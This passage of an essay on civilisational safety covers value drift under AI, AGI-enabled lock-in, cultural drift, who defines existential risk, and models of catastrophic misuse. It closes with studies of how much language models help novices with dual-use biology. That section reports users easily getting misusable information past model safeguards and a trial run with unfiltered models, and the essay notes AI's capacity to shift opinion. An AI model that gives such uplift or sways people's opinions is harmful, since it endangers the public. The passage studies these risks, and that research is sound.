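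One of Christiano's reasons was that the problem would be severe only if several things were all true. For example, values must be very sensitive to people's surroundings, and AI must speed up harmful changes much more than it speeds up our understanding of how to prevent them, which he thought perhaps 50 per cent likely. He also thought that people who cared about the problem could already handle it fairly well if they had AI that did what they wanted. The AI could manage their affairs and compete on their behalf while they reflected at their own pace, away from these pressures, and they could take control when they were ready. Finally, he thought the main obstacle was that most people don't care whether their values drift, and more research would not change that.

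This last point is not very reassuring, because if most people take no precautions, the loss could be large even if good precautions exist. Dai asked whether Christiano thought that the loss was large but mostly unavoidable, or that people who don't mind their values drifting lose nothing by it.

The second possibility depends on whether values can be correct. Christiano had described the problem in terms of society's preferences about how its values evolve. Dai replied that mathematicians would not describe their own work this way, because they want their beliefs to be true, and their preferences about how those beliefs change are only guesses about how to reach the truth. If some values are correct in the way mathematical beliefs can be true, a society that drifts away from them loses something even if nobody in it objects.

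They disagreed much less about what to do. By Dai's count, about twenty people were then working mainly on what AI systems try to do, and nobody was working full time on the corruption of values. He argued that even if the risk from corrupted values were ten times smaller, it deserved at least two people. Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one.

### How an institution could keep its aims for millions of years

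People who feared such changes might tell their AI to protect them from all value drift. Dai worries about this too, because an AI that could not distinguish drift from moral progress might prevent both.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could do the same on a much larger scale and keep its aims stable for at least millions of years. This would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim only that such stability would be feasible and say little about how likely it is.

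No government has come close to it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years when it lost a war. Other regimes have fallen to their own soldiers, or changed direction when an old leader died. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution might remove each of these sources of change.

An institution with AGI would first need a detailed record of its aims. Writing is not enough, because later generations can't question the writers about new dilemmas. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing. The institution could instead preserve a whole mind and consult it whenever a new dilemma came up. This might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

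Digital storage could preserve such a mind almost perfectly. Suppose that each stored bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, roughly the rate for some ordinary computer memory, and that these errors are independent. If the institution stores five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value once a day, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) has only about a 0.01 per cent chance of any error in a billion years. With three copies, there would be about two million errors. The institution would also need duplicates in several places, so that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

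An AI's values might drift even if the original mind is stored perfectly, because an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its values. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision. It could brief several copies separately, give each the evidence in a different order, and see whether they agreed. It could also frequently reset the AI systems that did its everyday work, and have less experienced copies check what they proposed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that if these minds had moral standing, treating them this way might itself be a moral catastrophe.

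The institution would also have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may change sides, but loyal AI systems could do all the essential work instead. If the institution were already dominant, perhaps as a world government, it would then mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to found a civilisation elsewhere in space.

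Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are fairly confident about storage and enforcement, but less confident that anyone could build AI with such stable aims. They think stability would be easiest for an institution willing to stop all technological and social progress. That would be a very large sacrifice, though a fanatical government might make it.

Lock-in usually means that later generations cannot change a society's values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead define it as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some important feature of the future will turn out. They acknowledge that this also covers a thoughtful society that is still open to argument but has already considered most of the arguments. That society and one that cannot change its values might both hold the same values for a million years, but only the thoughtful one could correct a mistake if somebody found one.

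### Keeping the words and losing the meaning

A locked-in society could preserve its values and still misinterpret them. For example, a civilisation might have the permanent aim of producing as much pleasure as possible, and so make "hedonium", a hypothetical form of matter that produces the most pleasure for the resources it uses. An AI then finds a persuasive but mistaken argument that a new design would be twice as efficient. Every AI shares the same flaw in reasoning, so they all accept the argument. They rebuild everything to the new design, which produces something other than pleasure, and believe they are serving their original aim better than ever.

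Consulting more copies would not prevent this, because they would all make the same mistake, as would news sources that all rely on the same AI model. Resetting them would not help either, because the original mind had the same flaw.

The founders could lock in the original design instead of the general aim, but that design might also contain a mistake. They could also ban philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that even incoherent values might last if nobody were allowed to examine them. But people often have to answer philosophical questions before they can use a new technology safely. For example, someone deciding whether to replace her brain with a digital copy will want to know whether the copy would be her. A ban on philosophy might therefore have to restrict a good deal of engineering as well.

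A society that wanted to get things right could instead keep re-examining its conclusions, using people and AI systems that reason in different ways. This seems much more likely to uncover a shared mistake, but it also leaves the society's values open to change.

### Are cultures already drifting?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks modern societies are already changing their values in a dangerous way. He explains in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that students of cultural evolution assume people mostly inherit their values and norms from others rather than working out which are best. Natural selection then acts on the people and communities that hold these values and norms.

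In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that this process worked well until a few centuries ago, when the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them reluctant to change. If one adopted harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it, often after a war, famine or epidemic. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then, he thinks, into a single culture shared by elites worldwide. Cultures now rarely die, because of peace and wealth. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, so norms have more to adapt to. People also admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with their culture's survival.

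Hanson does not think this affects technology and business methods, which still improve quickly because one company can try a new idea without waiting for the rest of society. It is much harder for one person to change a norm about marriage or schooling. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, compares this to biology, where, in his view, evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. A culture with no rivals is like the only species in a world, because no better-adapted competitor exists to replace it.

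Low fertility is his most plausible example. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and small religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every twenty years, to eventually take over. A group of 300,000 that kept doubling this fast would number nearly ten billion after three centuries. But this requires fifteen doublings in a row, and the group would have to keep its customs long after it grew too large to live apart from everyone else.

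Some of Hanson's readers object that "drift" is the wrong word. Biologists use it for random change, but values may spread through selection, which favours ideas that are good at spreading even when they do not help the communities that adopt them. An idea can gain followers by leading people to spend their lives teaching and preaching it, even if they then have fewer children. On this view, science and technology stay useful because successful ideas in those fields usually help the people who hold them, whereas a successful moral idea may not.

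The two explanations suggest different remedies. If values change at random, a society could slow the changes or keep many separate cultures so that some stay healthy. If harmful ideas spread by outcompeting others for attention, slower change would only delay them, and it would be better to change what makes ideas spread. Hanson's account allows for both, since it includes predictable changes, such as a return to the habits of our forager ancestors, as well as random ones. It is hard to tell which matters more. Birth rates have fallen in many countries, which would be surprising if each culture were drifting independently, but much less so if they all copy the same elite.

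Cultural drift, as Hanson uses the term, also differs from value drift. He worries about norms that make a culture less likely to last, but people might endorse some of these norms after careful reflection. A couple may have good reasons for wanting one child, for example. Conversely, a culture could survive by being warlike and cruel. Hanson answers that a culture must survive to achieve anything else in the long run. This is a good reason to care about survival, but not to accept every norm that promotes it. Even Hanson finds the obvious remedies unattractive, since more war, poverty and disease would strengthen selection but do terrible harm, and dividing the world into isolated cultures would slow innovation.

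### Can a civilisation choose its own values?

People might instead steer their culture deliberately. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, asks whether humanity as a whole could do this. On his account, an autonomous agent makes its own choices and controls its actions through rational reflection. A civilisation would become more autonomous as it got better at reflecting on its direction and acting on its deeply held values. It could still change a great deal. Japan transformed its institutions during the nineteenth-century Meiji Restoration, yet arguably remained the same civilisation.

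Some theories of history leave no room for such choices. Individual people may be free while the course of history is not, just as gas molecules move in complicated ways while the pressure of the gas follows simple laws. Sandberg replies, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that history depends on ideas, and nobody can predict an idea before somebody has it. Small events can also have very large effects. The 1944 Bretton Woods conference created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and its outcome depended partly on who was there and on chance.

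Sandberg argues that a civilisation can have aims despite the disorder of history, because institutions make human behaviour more regular and combine what many people know. He describes how scientists noticed environmental damage, activists publicised it, and governments responded with laws and treaties. This process looks more like reflection than a market does, since a market may make a country rich without any trader intending it.

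These replies show that history is not fixed in advance, but they don't show that humanity chooses it. If the delegates at one conference set the course of the world economy, they made a choice and most other people went along with it. Sandberg himself thinks humanity has little autonomy now because nobody can make states cooperate reliably, although he believes it may slowly be gaining more. He doesn't think autonomy requires a single world ruler, since a person can be autonomous despite conflicting impulses. But this comparison has a serious drawback, because a person can suppress an impulse without harming anyone else, whereas suppressing a civilisation's conflicting impulses means suppressing people who disagree.

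Whether a civilisation can literally be an agent may therefore matter less than whether its members can notice a change in their values, argue about it and influence what happens next. AI could help them coordinate, or it could gradually take over so many decisions that they have little influence left. Sandberg points out that people will need good judgement to survive the greatest dangers, so they can't wait until those dangers have passed to think about their values, although the philosopher Will MacAskill's idea of a "long reflection" is often taken to suggest that they can.

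### Which changes should a society accept?

One possible test is whether people's earlier selves would have endorsed the change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a version of this for AI, in which an institution gives a less informed copy of a mind an accurate summary of what a more informed copy now wants. If the less informed copy were confident that the other had broken a rule it never wanted broken, this would be a sign of drift. Such a test would catch many disasters, but it would also have blocked the abolition of slavery if it had been put to slave-owners in eighteenth-century Jamaica, who would have rejected abolition even if they had understood exactly what it meant. The people they enslaved would have welcomed it, so the result depends on whose earlier selves one asks.

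Another test is whether people endorse the change after reflecting on it. This would allow slave-owners to learn that they were wrong. But if people reflect only after their values have changed, the society whose government made its citizens content by bypassing their judgement passes the test, because they sincerely say that they are happy. One could ask instead what people would think under ideal conditions, with full information and unlimited time. Nobody can carry out that test, and the answer might depend on the order in which people heard the arguments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat this dependence as another sign that something has gone wrong.

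A society could also require every change to be reversible. It could then experiment and go back if it disliked the result, without having to know in advance which values were right. But some good changes are very hard to reverse. Once women have the vote, a government that wanted to take it away would face an electorate that is half female. A strict rule would therefore forbid giving women the vote as well as a dictator's abolition of elections, which is also hard to reverse. It would also allow a cruel law that a later parliament could repeal, although repeal would do nothing for people who had already died under it.

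Finally, a society could judge a change by how it came about, and accept whatever resulted from open debate and a free vote. This is easier to check than the results of ideal reflection. Yet slavery in the United States ended through a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and Congress passed the amendment abolishing it while the seceded states had no representatives there. If a fair process were essential, abolition would not have been acceptable. One could reply that the process had been unfair from the start, because millions of enslaved people had no vote. That is surely right, but it means that people must answer some moral questions before they can say which processes are fair.

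All these tests are more useful as warnings than as vetoes. If an earlier generation would have been horrified by a change, or if the change would be hard to undo, people have reason to take longer over it and hear more objections. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. That would protect a society from many accidents while still letting it learn, but its members would have to agree on who may vote and whose reflection counts.

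## Who decides what counts as safe

Most definitions of a safe civilisation come from a small group of academics, many of them in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Cremer and Kemp object that the most influential definitions depend on moral views that few people outside the group hold. They think this matters because the group has influence. Its ideas appear in a report by the UN Secretary-General, and donors, several of them billionaires, have given the field hundreds of millions of dollars.

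### Three moral assumptions

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs in it. The first, transhumanism, is that it would be valuable for people to explore ways of living beyond their present biology, perhaps with far longer lives or as minds running on computers. The second, total utilitarianism, is that people should produce as much total well-being as possible, so adding happy people improves the world. The third, strong longtermism, is that in at least some situations people ought to do whatever they expect to be best for the very distant future. Anyone who accepts all three will think that humanity could lose something enormous even if nobody now alive suffers.

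Under Bostrom's early definitions of existential risk, it is an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a nuclear war that kills everybody in the same category as a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without any major new technology. The two need not be equally bad to belong to one category, but many people would not regard the second as a catastrophe at all.

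The evidence that these beliefs are rare is suggestive but thin. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, and total utilitarians are only some of these. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. But the first survey covered only philosophers, and the second left out people who would agree with the society but had not joined it. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would agree if asked. They also accept that a rare view may be correct, but argue that relying on a single unusual view is dangerous when the decisions affect everybody, because nobody can be sure which moral view is right.

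Later definitions refer to humanity's "potential" and so avoid naming any particular future. Ord proposes that people first make themselves safe and then work out together, in a "long reflection", what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't tell what threatens their potential until they have some idea of what it is. For example, Ord counts the permanent loss of civilisation, including farming, as a catastrophe, but someone who cares most about virtue or equality may ask why. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's early wording in this respect, because readers can at least see the values in it and reject them.

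These values also affect which remedies people consider. Ord thinks AI is the largest source of existential risk over the next century, yet Cremer and Kemp note that he recommends research on aligned AI rather than delaying or stopping AI development. That is a natural choice for someone who thinks humanity would lose most of its future without advanced technology, but someone content with today's technology might prefer a ban.

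Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate four questions that the usual definitions combine: how likely a global catastrophe is, how likely extinction is, how bad extinction would be, and what kinds of society are good. Scientists can work on the probabilities without settling the moral questions. For the last question, they suggest starting with a list of dystopias that most moral views reject, which should be easier than agreeing on an ideal. They also propose recruiting researchers with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, surveying the public, and submitting policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

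As they acknowledge, the separation can't be complete, because every assessment of risk involves some values. For example, Bostrom's later threshold for civilisational devastation refers only to deaths and world output, so a reader can use it without accepting any of the three beliefs. But it still involves a choice about whose losses count.

### Whose civilisation?

Bostrom likens the inventions behind Europe's conquest of the Americas to a black ball for the peoples who lived there. In PRI's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019), researchers estimate that 56 million indigenous people, about 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas, had died by the early 1600s, after Europeans brought measles, smallpox and other diseases. Koch (2019) investigated whether plants growing back on the abandoned land had helped to cool the planet.

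This would not count as the devastation of a civilisation under a measure based on world population. About 10 per cent of humanity died, which is below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. The estimates imply that some 62 million of the world's roughly 560 million people lived in the Americas, so the toll would have been only 11 per cent even if all of them had died. World output almost certainly didn't halve either. Figures for that period are very rough, but the Americas could have produced half of the world's output only if each person there had produced about eight times as much as a person elsewhere.

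Today, about one person in eight lives in the Americas, which account for roughly a third of world output. If all of them died tomorrow, the direct losses would not reach either threshold, but the economic chaos that followed probably would.

Bostrom could reply that his definition covers any event "at least as bad as" the death of 15 per cent of humanity, and that the end of entire peoples, with their languages and institutions, may be worse than the same number of deaths spread evenly around the world. This is reasonable, but it relies on a moral judgement that the percentage was supposed to make unnecessary. He never claimed that smaller disasters were unimportant, but a world could still meet his standard while the peoples of a continent disappeared.

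Even estimates of the number of dead depend on whose records scholars trust. According to the same article, as published by The World (2019), some scholars in the early twentieth century arrived at extremely low population estimates by relying on colonial records, in which colonists had counted people after disease had already ravaged them.

A different rule might count the loss of half of any people as a catastrophe. This would include what happened in the Americas, but it would also treat 100 deaths in a community of 200 as equivalent to 170 million deaths in the United States. Someone would also have to decide which groups are separate peoples. Bostrom makes a similar decision in a note about the inhabitants of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde, who may have caused their own decline by cutting down their forests. He calls them "cultures" or local populations, so they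 are not exceptions to his claim that no civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions.

No single number is enough to judge whether a civilisation is safe. A threshold for the whole world is useful in an argument about world government, but a society assessing its own civilisation also has to consider the safety of the peoples within it, including those too small to affect the totals.

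### Which harms belong under "safety"?

People also disagree about which kinds of harm to count. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe how the meaning of "safety" has widened in debates about AI. Engineers have usually called a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. Writers on AI now also apply the word to milder harms, such as low mood, and to different kinds of harm, such as discrimination, damage to democracy and existential risk. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls this sort of widening "concept creep". For instance, "bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child, but now covers milder acts and the behaviour of adults at work.

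Supporters of a broad definition think a narrow one overlooks much of the harm AI does. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue that people use unchecked digital technology to gain power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy, so making AI safe includes protecting both. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted the government's definition to cover changes to politics and the economy, and poor working conditions in the AI industry, as well as accidents and misuse.

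Critics answer that the word "safety" stops being useful when it has so many meanings. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers.

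Widening the meaning of "safety" means that developers who call a system safe have to explain which harms they mean, but a company can also pass off an ordinary product improvement as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening is good overall. They consider the word's scope "inherently political" because it affects which research gets money, whose expertise counts and what regulators do. They also note that political actors sometimes widen a concept deliberately to make a problem seem more serious.

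In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in which safety for AI systems covers psychological harm but not systemic harm (widespread damage to communities and institutions). They define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress, but a system would be unsafe only if it posed an unacceptable risk of such harm. One of their examples is Dora, an automated assistant that talks to patients by phone for Britain's health service. If Dora handles all the easy cases, doctors may see only difficult ones and burn out sooner, and exhausted doctors make more mistakes. British law provides a precedent, since the Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

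Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harm mainly because safety engineers have no good way to assess it. In a standard method called bow-tie analysis, an engineer writes an unwanted event, such as a chatbot producing abusive messages, in the middle of a diagram. She puts the causes and measures that might prevent the event on the left, and the consequences and measures that might limit the damage on the right. This diagram is much harder to draw for the decline of a democracy, which may have no single central event and may depend on wages, elections and television as much as on any chatbot. They would leave such harms to the wider study of ethical AI.

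This division of labour is sensible for someone testing a product, but less convincing as a permanent boundary. Safety engineers once left out environmental damage too, and later learned to assess it with the help of other experts. For a whole civilisation, the proposal would leave out too much. Suppose a government made its citizens content by bypassing their judgement. This would cause them no distress, and Fearnley and colleagues list the loss of mental autonomy among systemic harms, so the society might be perfectly safe by their definition.

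But the critics are right that "safe" should not simply mean "good". If every injustice made a society unsafe, people could no longer ask how much freedom or equality they should give up for safety. One way to draw the line is to ask whether a harm threatens people's ability to notice and correct what has gone wrong. A biased hiring program is unjust, but its victims may be able to expose it and sue. Such programs become a matter of civilisational safety if they keep a group out of every position from which its members could change the rules. This test still involves judgement, and it can understate how urgent a long-lasting injustice is to the people who suffer it.

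### What nearly everyone agrees on

Some outcomes are bad on almost any moral view, so a society may not need a shared philosophy to protect itself from them. Cremer and Kemp largely concede this about extinction. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born, but she and a total utilitarian could both support a programme to detect dangerous asteroids.

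People who agree that extinction would be bad might still disagree completely about how much to spend on preventing it. Suppose that a policy lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. If only the eight billion people now alive count, it saves 8,000 lives on average. One low estimate that Cremer and Kemp cite puts the number of people who could still live on Earth at 10¹⁶, or ten thousand trillion. If they all count equally, the same policy saves ten billion lives on average. The agreement is enough to count extinction as a danger, but not to show how much people should sacrifice to avoid it. It also helps much less with disputed outcomes, such as a future without new technology.

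Another reply is that some threats may arrive before people agree on what counts as safe. Bostrom argues that protection would sometimes have to exist before anybody made the dangerous invention, since the first misuse could come soon afterwards. This is a good reason to act early on dangers that nearly everyone recognises, particularly with measures that cost little and are easy to stop. People can monitor disease outbreaks or improve air filters without first agreeing on what humanity's potential is.

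Urgency is a much weaker reason for letting a few experts make permanent changes than temporary ones, especially changes such as giving governments emergency powers or constant surveillance. Cremer and Kemp also cite urgency in support of their own position, since people are already choosing which risks to take. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have typically taken months, which is too slow for a crisis but not for deciding in advance what a government may do in one.

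### Can the public decide?

Cremer and Kemp expect democratic decisions to be wiser as well as fairer. They cite theoretical work suggesting that a varied group can solve problems better than a more uniform group of more capable people. They also think voters restrain extreme plans, because people rarely accept a risk of mass death if they might die themselves. As evidence, they mention that democracies prevent famines, although not malnutrition, and that surveys show little public support for using nuclear weapons.

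A democratic check protects only people who have a vote. A European assembly in 1500 could have debated the voyages to America carefully and still ignored the people who lived there, since none of them would have been present. An assembly of 150 people drawn at random from the whole world would have included about 17 from the Americas. The other members could have outvoted those 17, but would have had to hear them. Future generations can't attend even a perfectly representative assembly, so its members would have to speak for them.

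Voters can also be wrong about facts. Many experts complain that the public is too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Cremer and Kemp take this as a sign that people do care about risk, but it could equally mean that people worry about the wrong risks. This makes their separation of questions useful. An assembly has no special insight into how easily someone could make a pathogen, but it has a much better claim than a panel of biologists to decide how much privacy people should give up to stop that from happening.

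The most serious objection to public participation is that somebody can capture it. Random selection makes it hard to pack an assembly with supporters, but the organisers still choose the question, the witnesses and the briefing papers. Cremer and Kemp note that answers to surveys about future people depend heavily on how researchers frame the questions. If AI models can shift opinion by about 13 points in one conversation, whoever supplies an assembly's AI adviser might influence its verdict.

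This objection shows that an assembly is not enough by itself, but it is not a reason to leave the decision to experts. A small field that depends on a few rich donors is easier to capture than several assemblies with different organisers, particularly if the assemblies publish their evidence and others can challenge it. Small or distant peoples would need further protection, such as guaranteed seats or a right to delay a decision, because even an honest majority can decide that losing someone else's civilisation is acceptable.

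## How likely is catastrophic misuse by a few people

An assembly needs some idea of how likely an attack is before it decides how much privacy people should give up to prevent it. Past attacks are a poor guide, because no individual or small group has ever come close to devastating civilisation. It is easier to split the risk into parts and estimate each one.

The expected harm per year is the number of people with access to a dangerous enough technology, multiplied by the share of them who try to use it in a given year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a success causes. Suppose 1,000 people could make a certain pathogen, each has a one in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success kills 1.2 billion people, roughly Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The chance of disaster is then 0.1 per cent a year. In almost every year nobody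 dies, but the expected toll is 1.2 million deaths a year.

These factors usually change together. If a technique becomes easier, more people can use it, their attempts succeed more often, and some people who were deterred by the difficulty may now try. If each of the first three factors tripled, the risk would be 27 times as high.

### Sotos's model

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, examined whether civilisations might destroy themselves quickly enough to explain why astronomers have never found another one. In his model, *E* is the number of actors who could end civilisation, and *P* is the chance that each one does so in a given year. Civilisation survives only if every actor refrains every year, so its chance of lasting *y* years is (1 − *P*)ᴱʸ. This falls to one half after about 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years.

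With 1,000 actors and a *P* of one in a million, the risk of disaster is about 0.1 per cent a year, or 1 per cent over ten years, and civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of lasting about 690 years. Sotos counts only actors who have everything they need and assumes that they never fail, so his *P* combines the chance of trying with the chance of succeeding.

To see how large *E* might become, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million authors' names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. If somebody discovered a genetic technique that could end civilisation, these people might be able to use it.

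| Actors who could end civilisation | Even odds of survival if *P* is one in a million | Even odds of survival if *P* is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 690 years | 690,000 years |
| 180,000 | 4 years | 3,900 years |
| 1.56 million | 5 months | 440 years |

The lower rows describe a possible future. Sotos says that far fewer people were engineering organisms, and nobody has discovered such a technique. The column values are a bigger problem, because he has data for *E* but none for *P*. He concludes that human civilisation would probably last decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about people's behaviour. But most people see one in a million and one in a billion as both very small, although choosing one over the other changes the answer a thousandfold.

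### Constant risk, independent actors and no defence

Sotos's basic model keeps the risk constant, which he admits is unlikely. If the number of actors in the first example grew by 2 per cent a year, civilisation would reach even odds of disaster after about 135 years instead of 690. If the risk kept falling fast enough, as in Ord's example of a risk that drops by a tenth each century, the disaster would probably never happen. Whether the risk is rising or falling therefore matters more over the long run than its exact level today.

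Sotos also gives every actor the same *P*. He says civilisation would have a shorter life if *P* varied around the same average. This is right if some actors are more dangerous than others. In the extreme case, someone learns the technique in order to use it, and his *P* is practically 1. But the average is also uncertain, and this uncertainty has the opposite effect. Suppose all 1,000 actors have the same *P*, which is equally likely to be two in a million or zero. The average is still one in a million, but civilisation has about a 50 per cent chance of lasting 5,000 years, compared with less than 1 per cent if *P* were definitely one in a million.

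In Sotos's model, the actors don't influence one another. Bostrom expects that once somebody had destroyed a city, the idea would be familiar everywhere and more people would think of copying it. This can't happen in Sotos's model because the first attack ends civilisation. Real attacks would be more likely to fail or to kill a limited number of people. They might inspire imitators, but they would also alert the police and vaccine makers. Attackers who need accomplices also have to trust them. If each of five conspirators independently has a 20 per cent chance of giving the plot away, it has only about a one in three chance of staying secret.

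In the model, an effective defence would reduce the number of actors who could end civilisation, but Sotos doubts that this number would stay at zero for long. If living things had a million weaknesses, and each took a year to protect, people would be exposed for a million years. A defence also has to reach billions of people before the disease does, and officials have to decide to use it in time.

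These are good reasons not to rely on inventing a cure after an attack. They are weaker reasons to doubt general protection, because clean indoor air would hinder many airborne diseases at once, including ones nobody had identified. The model's results also depend heavily on its assumption that every attack ends civilisation. If only one in a hundred did, civilisation in the first example would have an even chance of surviving for about 69,000 years.

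### What halving the number of attackers would achieve

In Sotos's model, halving either *E* or *P* doubles civilisation's expected lifespan. But Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities, such as easy nukes, by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many destroyers a new technology would require. The cut is 10 per cent if the possible numbers span three powers of ten, and 5 per cent if they span six.

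Halving the number of people who are willing to cause a disaster and have the technology to do so removes a larger share of the risk when that number is already small. Suppose a disaster requires between one and a million such people, with each tenfold range equally likely. If there are ten, the chance of disaster is about 17 per cent. Halving the number to five lowers the chance to about 12 per cent, which removes nearly a third of the risk.

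Bostrom and Sotos disagree less than it seems, because Sotos treats the annual risk as small and known. The benefit of halving the risk depends on the expected number of civilisation-ending attacks over the next century if nothing stops them. If that number is 100, halving it makes no difference. If it is 0.001, civilisation will probably be fine either way. Halving matters most between these extremes. If the expected number is one, halving it reduces the chance of at least one attack from 63 to 39 per cent.

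If the expected number of catastrophic attacks could be anything from a thousandth to a thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance of disaster averages about 54 per cent. Halving the number of attackers lowers this to about 49 per cent, which is close to Bostrom's result. With this much uncertainty, a society needs measures that reduce the danger by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Changing people's motives is unlikely to do that, but keeping a technique out of most people's reach might.

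### How many people would try?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy and the police could not deter them. That would be over 8,000 people today. He has no survey to support this figure, and a reliable one is hard to imagine. He points to computer hackers, some of whom have attacked cities' public services for money, while others seem to act from political conviction or curiosity. But as he says, far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer.

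The risk depends on how many people are both willing and able to cause a catastrophe. If one in a million of Sotos's 180,000 experienced authors were willing, the expected number would be 0.18, which gives about a 16 per cent chance that at least one such person exists. If everybody on Earth had the same ability, the expected number would rise to 8,000 through wider access alone, since the share of willing people is unchanged.

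This assumes that biologists are as likely as anyone else to want to kill millions of people. They may be less likely, since they have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice. But a person or group determined to kill that many can study biology, or recruit people who have.

In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, plenty of money and several trained scientists. It tried to make biological weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, and released what it had made in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody. In one, the sect used a harmless strain of anthrax, of a kind that vets use to vaccinate animals. Its attacks with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, killed about twenty people in total, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

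Sceptics see Aum as proof that money, degrees and murderous intent are not enough to cause a catastrophe. Its scientists worked in secret, under a leader it was dangerous to contradict, so outsiders could not correct their mistakes. Some of those mistakes, such as trouble growing or spreading an organism, may have come from a lack of practical skill. But choosing a harmless strain shows a lack of knowledge, which a well-informed adviser could supply.

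Aum is also only one case, and very few groups are known to have made a serious attempt. Even if one attempt in ten succeeded, there would be a 35 per cent chance that the first ten all failed. The record shows that success is not easy, but there have been too few attempts to tell a success rate of one in ten from one in a thousand.

More recent cases are harder to interpret. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian, describes an alleged plot in India in 2025, in which police suspected a doctor and several others of using chatbots and AI search tools to find out how to produce the poison ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so even a successful attack would have fallen far short of devastating a civilisation. The case is evidence that people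 with terrible intentions consult chatbots, but we can learn little from it about the other factors.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

Early studies found that AI gave would-be attackers little help. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review several of them in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 improved their answers about biological threats only slightly, if at all, compared with the internet alone. The research institute RAND asked teams to plan attacks and found no significant difference between plans made with and without a language model.

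Later models have helped much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices difficult problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four sets of problems that both attempted. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this comparison probably overstates the novices' advantage.

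Zhang and colleagues had just 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice problems. But the effect was large, and two other findings are worrying. AI models working alone often beat the novices using them, so people with more practice might get more out of the same models. About 90 per cent of participants also reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

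Laboratory work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. One group had the internet, while the other also had leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

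Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the group without AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut people's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubled them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

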